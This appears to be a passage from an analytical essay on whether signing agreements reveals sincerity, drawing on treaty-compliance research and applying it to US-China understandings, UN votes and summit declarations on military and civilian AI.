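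The timing supports the idea that China was in no hurry. It agreed at Xi's last meeting with President Biden, two months before Biden left office, when his team had little time to ask for more. Xi said at the same meeting that he was ready to work with the new administration. But deadlines also produce agreements in ordinary negotiations, and a sincere government that had bargained for a year might have finished on the same day.

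It seems most likely that Beijing was wary of the American agenda and didn't much want to automate its launches anyway. If so, the year of talks is decent evidence that China thought the sentence meant something, but weak evidence that it would keep the norm under pressure. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the latter looks generous, and would raise a 50% probability to 60%.

American officials could draw firmer conclusions than outsiders because they saw the drafts, knew who had crossed out what, and could compare Chinese objections from one month to the next. A final text omits most of this, so a long negotiation can make an agreement much more credible to the officials involved without making it more credible to anyone else.

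### The Shenzhen understanding

Two years later the two governments reached a broader understanding with far less visible effort. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

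The Chinese account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the government's website, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's call rather than a joint agreement, and it doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Trump's remarks on Taiwan but none of his remarks on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

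Xi's phrase wasn't new either. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) quotes it in a headline from 24 September, when Xi was visiting the White House. The part of the understanding that the Chinese account supports predates the meeting by about eight weeks, so Xi can't have conceded it there.

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The omission may matter because the two governments had put AI commitments in writing in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, a communication channel for AI incidents, and the arrival of two giant pandas at a zoo in Atlanta. The White House published its own statement the same day, according to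 Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If both sides considered it settled, a rule about who may start a military operation would seem important enough to include.

On the other hand, official accounts of these summits often differ. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, reports that after an earlier summit in Beijing in May 2026, the White House fact sheet named rare earths and China's main readout didn't. The commentary mainly argues that the two governments define "strategic stability", the phrase they had agreed on, differently. An omission from a Chinese readout doesn't prove that Xi agreed to nothing. But China included the Lima sentence in its summary, so it was willing to publish a commitment of this kind at least once.

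| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" military actions |
| American account | Written readout | Television interview with the Treasury secretary |
| Chinese account | Official summary making the same point | Xi urges that AI stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
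| Known bargaining | About a year | None |

Bessent's interview is weaker evidence of Xi's intentions than a firm agreement would be, because an American official might announce an agreement even if Xi had only said something vague and friendly. Suppose 95% of sincere leaders and 90% of insincere ones would firmly agree to such a rule, which gives agreement a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Suppose also that an American official would announce an agreement 90% of the time after a firm agreement and 50% of the time after a vague, friendly response. The official would then announce an agreement after 88% of meetings with sincere leaders and 86% of meetings with insincere ones, a ratio of about 1.02. Under these assumptions, hearing of the agreement from the American side removes more than half of its already small value as evidence.

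The rule's scope makes it more surprising that governments agreed so easily. An army could lose real advantages if it can't let machines start conventional operations, but it loses very little by leaving nuclear launches to humans. Governments that expected to keep the conventional ban should have had more to argue about, starting with the meaning of "major". Fearon's argument would suggest that they didn't expect anyone to enforce it. However, they may have argued in private, or agreed on a principle and left the details to the November exchange on AI.

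A week later, on 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Chip policy gives no sign of a trade, since the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips that same week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments' accounts of that meeting contain matching sentences on the Shenzhen understanding, it will meet the standard of Lima. If Bessent's version is missing again, the understanding will be hard to keep treating as an agreement.

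### Talking without signing

Some sceptics would prefer that these talks never produce a signed text. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, the R Street Institute supported dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warned that talks can drift into formal limits, which constrain only the party that honours them and so give the other an advantage.

R Street gives two examples of failed treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention was violated in secret. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships, failed openly when Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. R Street sees a great risk of both failures with AI, because AI has no equivalent of tonnage to measure, and a programme that obeys the rules looks the same as one that breaks them.

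Sullivan agrees with much of this. He writes that counting algorithms is harder than counting missiles, and that AI's civilian and military uses are harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. But he disagrees about what small agreements lead to. He told PBS that the Lima statement was something to "build on", whereas R Street worries that governments will build on such statements.

R Street's objection is weak against the Lima sentence, because an honest government gives up little by leaving nuclear launches to humans. The objection is much stronger against a binding version of the Shenzhen rule. If one army kept a human in every decision to fire and the other only pretended to, the honest army could lose battles because of it.

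Refusing to write anything down also has a drawback, because drafting forces each side to say which exceptions it wants. Negotiators can learn a good deal from the answers even if nobody signs the result. For example, an American negotiator could ask whether a missile battery firing automatically at incoming aircraft would count as a "major" action. An official from either country who wanted to exempt it would have to say so.

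## Do treaties and voluntary programmes attract those who would have complied anyway?

An official who says in a negotiation that a missile battery counts as a "major" action may be lying, and other governments might not find out until there is a war. Older treaties on money, torture and pollution are easier to study because researchers have decades of records showing who signed, who stayed out, and what both groups did before and afterwards.

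Signers often behave better than non-signers. This could be because signing changed their behaviour (*constraining*) or because the agreement attracted parties that would have behaved that way anyway (*screening*). Constraining matters most to someone deciding whether to promote a treaty, and screening to someone judging a signer's intentions.

### Who signs a cycling pledge?

A company asks its 100 employees to pledge to cycle to work. Forty of them already cycle, and 36 of those sign. The other 60 drive, and four of them sign because their manager is watching. Nobody changes how they travel, but the pledge looks very effective because a month later 90% of the signers cycle, compared with 7% of the non-signers.

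The list of signers still helps identify who cycles. Cyclists were 13.5 times as likely to sign as drivers (90% versus about 7%). A signature is weaker evidence of who will still cycle in January, when driving is more tempting.

Selection can also make a useful agreement look harmful. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) gives the example of a drug that sick people choose to take and healthy people don't. Anyone who later compared the two groups might conclude that the drug makes people ill. Doctors avoid this mistake by assigning patients to the drug at random, but nobody can assign governments to treaties that way.

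### A promise about currency rules

Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as an importer buying dollars to pay a supplier. They can't formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF doesn't reward governments for making it or punish them for refusing. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than others in similar circumstances. She argued that accepting it constrained them, because investors would lose trust in a government that broke its word.

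Von Stein re-examined Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signers restricted payments in 26% of the years on record, and non-signers in 76%. Signers account for about 70% of the years without restrictions and 21% of the years with them, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, so signing is quite informative by the standards of this subject.

However, much of the compliance began before countries signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. With other measured factors held constant, countries in those four years restricted payments about as often as countries that had already signed. This was largely because the IMF usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

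Von Stein also allowed for traits that nobody can measure, such as how firmly a government believes in open markets. Her model has three linked equations. One predicts which countries sign, and the other two predict restrictions, separately for signers and non-signers, from facts such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. If countries that signed more readily than predicted also restricted payments less than predicted, some hidden trait probably influenced both. Among signers, the parts of signing and restriction that the equations left unexplained had a correlation of −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1.

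After accounting for hidden traits, she estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year after lifting restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screening device, because the effort of qualifying deters governments that don't mean to comply. Signing is an unusually good example of a costly signal because qualifying mainly requires removing restrictions, which an insincere government doesn't want to do.

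Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They agree that countries don't sign at random, and point out that nobody would take the promise seriously if they did. But they argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that signs sincerely may later run short of foreign currency and be tempted to impose restrictions, and it will try harder to avoid them because it has staked its reputation. Good behaviour before signing could also be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to join. Von Stein doubts this because countries were more likely to impose restrictions in later years than in the year they signed, which would be surprising if they were protecting their reputations.

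Simmons and Hopkins also distrust her statistics. Her model relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden traits vary, and one of its variables predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for hidden traits but kept the rest of her model, the 13-point effect rose only to about 16 points. Most of the gap between her result and the original 27 points therefore came from other choices, mainly how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions.

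They prefer *matching*, which compares each signer with a non-signer that looked the same beforehand:

1. They took 66 countries that signed and followed each for six years, covering the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after.
2. As possible partners, they collected 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country didn't sign.
3. They estimated how likely each country was to sign from what they could observe about it. To capture political will, they included its openness to foreign capital and its membership of the main trade agreement of the time.
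4. They paired each signer with a non-signer that had imposed restrictions equally often in the first four years and had been about as likely to sign.

This gave them partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and 24.2 in the year after. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, 3.9 to 43.1.

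Matching can't rule out hidden differences between governments, as Simmons and Hopkins accept. If two governments have identical records and only one signs, whatever led it to sign may also affect what it does next. The matched signers in the sample they describe were also unusual, since they still restricted payments 66% of the time just before signing, compared with 31% for signers in general. The countries that had reformed well before they signed, which are the best examples of screening, probably dropped out because no non-signer resembled them.

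Both sides may therefore be right about different countries. Many had finished reforming before they signed, and their signing showed that they had reformed. Others reformed at about the time they signed, and the treaty may have helped them keep their reforms in place.

### High compliance with easy promises

A signer that complies may also have agreed to very little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responded to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement. Those scholars blamed most violations on unclear wording, lack of capacity and unforeseen events, and recommended help and discussion instead of punishment.

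Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts orchestras' mistakes in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years on one they expect to break.

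A treaty's *depth* is how much it changes what states do compared with having no treaty. Deeper treaties need more enforcement. In one numerical example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by abandoning the deal for a while. Threatening to abandon it for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. Even a threat to abandon it for ever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the deal as the cut gets deeper.

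Many arms treaties are shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at their existing number, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty was more demanding, and several members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. One exception is the START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. But the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so the treaty may have been less demanding than it seemed.

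A perfect record of keeping a shallow agreement, such as the New Delhi declaration, is therefore almost no evidence of sincerity.

Downs and colleagues suggest that states can get a deeper agreement by admitting only those that won't often need to break it. If an agreement requires 90 governments to cut 1 unit each, it can achieve at most 90 units. If it requires 10 units each and only 15 of them join, it can achieve 150. Observers would probably also learn more from the demanding agreement, since the 75 governments that stayed out would include most of those that didn't mean to comply. Downs and colleagues leave open whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership.

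The choice may not always be so stark. A small club may leave out the governments whose conduct matters most, and shallow agreements can also become deeper. Downs and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases as a shallow agreement, because most of the cuts came before states ratified it. But governments have tightened the protocol repeatedly since 1987, most recently in 2016.

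### Why governments that torture sign treaties against it

The IMF can find out fairly easily whether a country restricts payments, but torture happens out of sight, in police stations and prisons. Few governments want to quarrel with another about how it treats its own citizens. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. On a torture scale from 1 (least) to 5 (most), countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture (formally accepted it as binding) averaged 2.70, and the others averaged 2.76.

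The convention has an optional clause, Article 21, under which a state agrees that other states may file complaints against it. Countries that accepted the clause averaged 2.06, and those that hadn't averaged 2.85. The contrast is sharper still among reasonably democratic countries, those that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy:

| Torture score | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted the complaints clause |
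|---|---|---|
| 1 (least torture) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (most torture) | 51% | 2% |

Governments with the best records are almost exactly as likely to ratify as those with the worst, but about 21 times as likely to accept the clause. Both promises cover the same subject, but only the clause exposes the government to complaints.

The clause seems to screen countries without constraining them. After Hathaway accounted for war, economic development, democracy and other influences, countries that accepted the clause tortured no less than expected. Ratifying the convention itself was not associated with improvement either, and in one version of the analysis it was associated with slightly worse conduct than expected. She argues that governments earn credit for taking a position when nobody checks what they do, and that this can relieve the pressure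 for real change. She also allows that governments with bad records may be keener to ratify, and that outsiders may hear more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

In 2009 Simmons divided governments into three groups. Sincere ratifiers believe in the treaty and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers sign because other governments are signing and they expect to escape the consequences, at least for a while. Sincere non-ratifiers support the treaty's aims but stay out because of obstacles at home, such as a requirement that the legislature approve treaties by a large majority. Only in the first group does the decision on ratifying match the government's view of the treaty. Even so, Simmons thinks that most governments ratify because they intend to comply, and that the major treaties have reduced torture.

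One ratification is not enough to tell these groups apart. In a 2013 study, Yonatan Lupu estimated each state's preferences from all the treaties it had joined, much as other researchers do from UN votes, and then compared ratifiers with non-ratifiers that had similar preferences. He found that the UN convention on discrimination against women had improved women's rights, but found no such improvement from the torture convention.

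Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, studied 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996. The regimes that later signed the convention were already torturing more than those that never signed, by about a third of a standard deviation on Hathaway's scale. On another scale, they were roughly 15 percentage points more likely to fall into the worst category.

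Hollyer and Rosendorff think that these rulers sign because they intend to break the treaty. A ruler who signs and then loses power runs a greater risk of prosecution or extradition for torture. That risk worries a ruler who might have to step down, but matters much less to one determined to stay by any means. Opponents who see a ruler sign can infer that the ruler is determined to stay, and some give up. Signing is then a costly signal, in the strict sense, of ruthlessness rather than of an intention to comply.

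The theory predicts that signers stay in power longer. At any given time, they were about half as likely to lose office as comparable non-signers. Idriss Déby's government in Chad, which tortured extensively and faced armed opposition, signed in June 1995. Déby won a flawed election in 1996, and several rebel groups stopped fighting in 1997.

Another political scientist, James Vreeland, instead attributes the pattern to opposition parties. Where a dictator tolerates them, their activists provoke more repression and also press the government to sign treaties. Hollyer and Rosendorff ask why activists would demand a treaty that changes nothing. Their own account has a similar weakness, because it requires opposition groups to follow treaty ratifications and reason about extradition law. They also accept that their test can't show whether signers stay in power longer because opponents lose heart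 or because ruthless rulers last longer anyway. The finding that heavy torturers were more likely to sign is better supported than any explanation of it.

### Companies that join environmental programmes

Firms also sign up to norms that few people oppose. *The Regulation Dilemma* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) describes voluntary environmental codes, which often require a firm to set up an internal system to manage its environmental performance. Governments have also offered incentives to firms that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. These incentives may appeal more to firms with violations, because compliant firms have little to report.

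The best-known test concerns Responsible Care, a programme American chemical companies launched in the late 1980s after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association made the programme a condition of membership but had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Since companies had to join the programme to belong to the trade association, joining didn't show much about their environmental plans. Their slower improvement also suggests that, without penalties, the programme put little pressure on members.

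In 2010, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found a more hopeful pattern in Climate Challenge, a voluntary 1990s programme in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gases. Utilities that joined early tended to make real cuts, whereas late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. Early joiners faced more political pressure and depended more on regulators, so their better conduct needn't have come from better intentions. Late joiners could benefit from the reputation that earlier members had earned for the programme.

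An average over all members can hide a difference between early and late joiners. If 20 early joiners each cut emissions by 10% and 40 late joiners each let theirs rise by 5%, the programme appears to have achieved nothing, even though the joining date was a good predictor of each firm's behaviour. The same may apply to AI companies that sign a pledge before or after signing becomes normal.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

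Signing predicted conduct best where joining was inconvenient for parties that didn't intend to comply. The IMF reviewed a country's rules before encouraging it to sign Article VIII, and accepting the torture convention's complaints clause exposed a government to accusations. Ratifying the convention without that clause involved neither, and at least among dictatorships it attracted some governments that didn't intend to comply.

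Whether outsiders can observe compliance matters as much as the entry requirements. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but hardly anyone monitored them there, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. From 1978, a new convention required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which reduced the need to discharge oily water. The tanks were expensive, yet Downs and colleagues quote research that found almost perfect compliance. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks, and could bar or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

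The shipping companies presumably didn't start caring more about clean seas in 1978. The rule constrained them but revealed nothing about their intentions, so their compliance would be poor evidence of what they'd do in a port with no inspectors.

The norm of human control over weapons is hard for outsiders to verify, like the discharge limits. An army can keep a written record of human approval for every strike even if the officer had four seconds to look at a screen, and no foreign inspector will be there to see it. A rule about the AI chips in a data centre is more like the rule about tanks, because outsiders can count chips. Testing before release falls somewhere in between. Anyone can check whether a company published a safety report, but judging whether the testing was thorough requires access to the model and the staff.

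Von Stein could see what countries had done for years before they signed, but there is no comparable public record of how often each army lets a machine choose a target. A declaration that nearly everyone signs also leaves few non-signers for comparison. Even when many countries had stayed out, Simmons and Hopkins couldn't find comparable non-signers for about a third of their signers. Only 16 companies had signed the White House commitments after Apple joined in 2024, so even good data would support only cautious conclusions.

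An observer can still look for the features that made signatures informative elsewhere. One is whether a government had already given up something the norm forbids before it signed, as most signers of Article VIII had. Another is whether it accepts an optional clause, even a modest one, that opens it to challenge by others. A military AI agreement could, for example, include an optional clause that lets one signatory demand another's approval records for a disputed strike. If most governments signed the agreement but only some accepted that clause, accepting it would probably be much better evidence of sincerity than signing the agreement, though a government might also have good reason to refuse the clause if it had secrets unrelated to the norm.

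## What have governments revealed by signing or refusing AI declarations?

No agreement on military AI has an optional clause like that yet, but in December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked nuclear-armed governments for something similar. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect if they hadn't already, and to tell other governments voluntarily, within the limits of national security, how they apply them.

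General Assembly resolutions like this one aren't binding, and hardly anybody wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Yet none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

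Four of those nuclear-armed governments had already endorsed the principle, and the Assembly quoted them in the preamble. It noted the sentence that China and the United States agreed in Lima, and the long-standing French and British policy of keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

### The reasons governments gave

The First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, voted on the text a month before the full Assembly, and many delegations explained their votes there. France spoke for itself, the UK and the US. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives one reason for rejecting the text: it doesn't sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. In the next sentence, the three governments repeat their commitment to human control.

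Russia's delegate called the text premature, according to the United Nations' transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia thought it was a mistake to separate nuclear AI from wider questions of strategic stability, and wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion. It also objected that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

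According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained because it thought that the subject needed more discussion, that AI might improve command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that Pakistan thought the text left out AI risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and disclose information about them. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Israel and North Korea apparently gave no reason, since neither is listed among the delegations that explained their votes on this text in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record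 kept by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

The French, British and American complaint can't by itself explain a no vote, because other governments shared it and voted differently. Australia and Switzerland also wanted the text to say more about how AI could help, but they voted yes. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

The Assembly didn't ask anyone to keep AI out of nuclear command, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* points out that the wording doesn't necessarily rule out using it there. A government that rejects such a text for undervaluing AI probably expects to use AI at some stage between detecting an attack and ordering a launch. This part of its explanation is fairly believable, because governments that want to look careful have no obvious reason to exaggerate that interest.

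### Did they object to the principle or to the sponsors?

Any delegation can ask for a vote on a single paragraph before the vote on the whole text. France, Russia, the UK and the US requested votes on this resolution. In separate votes, the Assembly passed a paragraph about AI's technical flaws by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, and the paragraph that put the subject on the agenda for 2026 by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. It did not vote separately on the first paragraph, which contains the demand for human control.

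Governments did not vote separately on the paragraph containing the principle, so observers can't tell from the votes which governments disliked the principle and which accepted it but disliked the rest. A separate vote would have let governments that accepted only the principle vote yes on that paragraph and no on the whole, while those that disliked the principle had good reason to avoid one.

The resolution's first paragraph also goes beyond what some of these governments had promised. It covers the whole system that informs and carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. The request to publish policies may also have been an obstacle. China's delegate, speaking in the same committee about a different resolution, objected to turning nuclear transparency into uniform standards for every country.

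The Assembly voted on two other texts about AI or autonomy in weapons that day. One, on AI in the military domain, invited governments to exchange views in Geneva and passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The other, on autonomous weapons, passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed all three, as did Burundi, which has no nuclear weapons. Britain and France did not oppose or abstain on these two texts, so they seem to have objected to the text on nuclear weapons and not to the Assembly discussing military AI.

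The American objection to the military AI text looks broader. In its *Explanation of vote*, the Trump administration said it would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI. For its vote on nuclear command, it relied instead on the joint statement with Britain and France. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), so the change of administration probably explains the switch better than any change in the wording.

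The nuclear vote divided states much more than the other two. About 69% of those voting supported it, compared with 94% for the text on military AI. The nuclear vote scores 0.21 on p(1 − p), a measure of how informative a UN vote is, and the military AI vote scores 0.05. If the two votes discriminate equally well, the nuclear vote is about four times as informative.

But the vote may have been informative about states' positions on nuclear disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico put the text forward. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A resolution supporting that treaty passed on the same day by 119 to 45 with 12 abstentions. About as many states voted for the AI text, which suggests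 that the AI vote largely reproduced an old division over nuclear disarmament, with many of the treaty's opponents abstaining this time. Japan, for example, voted against the treaty resolution and abstained on the AI text.

The 118 supporters also had nothing to give up. Zimbabwe, for example, told the committee that nuclear weapons must stay under total human control, but it has none. Its vote shows what it wants from other governments, but not whether it would keep the norm itself.

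Suppose that nine in ten sincere nuclear-armed governments would decline to support a text like this, and that 19 in 20 insincere ones would. A refusal then lowers the probability that a government is sincere from 50% to about 49%. All nine nuclear-armed states declined, so an observer can use the result to rank them only by whether they opposed the text or abstained. Abstaining may show a little more sympathy for the principle, or just a dislike of voting with Washington.

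The Assembly voted on the First Committee's 2026 texts on 3 December, according to Akahata's *核禁条約参加呼びかけ/９年連続 国連総会決議/日本は反対* (2026). Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, focuses on the annual resolution urging states to join the prohibition treaty, which Japan again opposed. It is unclear whether there was a second vote on nuclear command systems.

On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. They reject the treaty, so they would presumably have stayed away whatever the conference said about AI.

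India later made its own statement on human control in the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller UN-linked body that works by consensus. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) finds that the statement expresses the same basic conviction as resolution 80/23. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat India's abstention as evidence that it did not support human control.

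### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on responsible AI in the military domain that produced a non-binding text. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the text from The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed the one from Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. Only 35 of the 85 governments at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

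The texts became more specific. The Hague's "call to action" stressed that military AI should comply with international law and that humans remain responsible for decisions. It invited governments to write national frameworks, but warned that adopting AI too slowly could put an army at a disadvantage. Seoul's "blueprint for action" added more practical measures and a sentence calling for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States used almost the same words a year later to explain their votes against resolution 80/23. The A Coruña text had 20 principles, including clear chains of command, testing, operator training, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

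China's position may have changed because the summits did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in Seoul that the first summit had been about reaching a shared understanding and the second was moving towards action. A change of government can't be the reason, because Xi led China throughout. The Seoul sentence covers the actions that *inform* a nuclear decision, which would include early warning. The sentence China accepted in Lima two months later covers only the decision itself.

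But the forums also differed, since a US ally was hosting dozens of governments in Seoul, whereas China was negotiating only with the United States in Lima. China's foreign ministry didn't say why it had declined to endorse the blueprint. China may accept human control of the launch decision but want to keep its options open on everything before it, or it may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington. Its actions in Seoul and Lima are equally consistent with both explanations.

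Participants in A Coruña gave Reuters several explanations for the drop in support. Delegates said strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even though the text wasn't binding. Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma in which no government is willing to restrict itself more than its adversaries do.

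If governments refused to sign because of the quarrel between allies, their refusals don't help predict how they will use AI in war. If Afina or Brekelmans is right, the refusals do help, because the governments that refused were those that expected the principles to constrain them. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea all signed despite being American allies, which counts a little against the quarrel as an explanation.

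Ukraine also signed. It is fighting a war in which both sides rely on drones, so limits on military AI could hurt it more than most countries, and its signature might be an unusually strong signal of its intentions. But Ukraine also depends on European governments that supported the text, and has good reason to please them.

The American refusal is harder to interpret. When the Trump administration explained its vote on the UN's military AI text, it said it welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. Three months later it declined to endorse a text from a summit outside the UN, so dislike of the UN can't be the whole explanation. The administration may object to multilateral commitments in general or to these principles in particular.

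### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits on civilian AI are a useful comparison because the United States and Britain switched positions twice. Both endorsed the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, refused the Paris statement in February 2025, and endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. China endorsed all three.

The United States and Britain both changed governments between Bletchley and Paris, from Biden to Trump and from Sunak's Conservatives to Starmer's Labour Party. That could explain the first switch in their positions but not the second, since Trump and Starmer were in office for both Paris and New Delhi. The second switch must have come from the text, the forum or the political circumstances.

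In the Bletchley declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The Paris statement focused more on access, sustainability and coordinating international governance. The New Delhi declaration consists largely of recognitions and voluntary frameworks. Unlike the military texts, these declarations became less demanding about safety over time, so signing a later one is even weaker evidence that a government intends to be careful.

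The American position is fairly consistent. The United States declined to sign the declaration in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. It endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The two decisions suggest that this administration will sign a statement of good intentions if it sees no step towards international governance in it. They reveal almost nothing about whether it thinks AI should be safe.

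Britain complained that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, which suggests it wanted a stronger text. But it later signed the New Delhi statement, which was, if anything, vaguer.

A more likely reason is that in early 2025 Britain didn't want to sign a statement that the new American administration had rejected. The prime minister's spokesperson denied following Washington's lead and claimed not to know the American reasons. We can't be certain which account is right, but Britain's later signature is easier to explain if the American position mattered, because by then the United States was signing too.

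### Autonomous weapons in two forums

Votes on autonomous weapons are easier to compare because the First Committee has held one every year since 2023. In 2025, 156 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 8 abstained, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In 2026, 163 voted in favour, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

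The rise in support from 156 to 163 may not mean that seven more governments had come to support limits. Between the committee vote in November 2025 and the Assembly vote on 1 December, support for the same text rose from 156 to 164. The number of states that voted also rose by eight, from 169 to 177, so higher attendance could account for the whole increase.

The more informative comparison is with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for years. The Assembly decides by majority and its resolutions only recommend, while the convention's members decide by consensus and could agree on binding rules. In 2025 the Assembly called on the convention's members to finish work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

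Their conference in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028 but no firm promise to limit the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which attributes the weaker result to Russian opposition. CNA's article of the same title also cites opposition from the United States, and says the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

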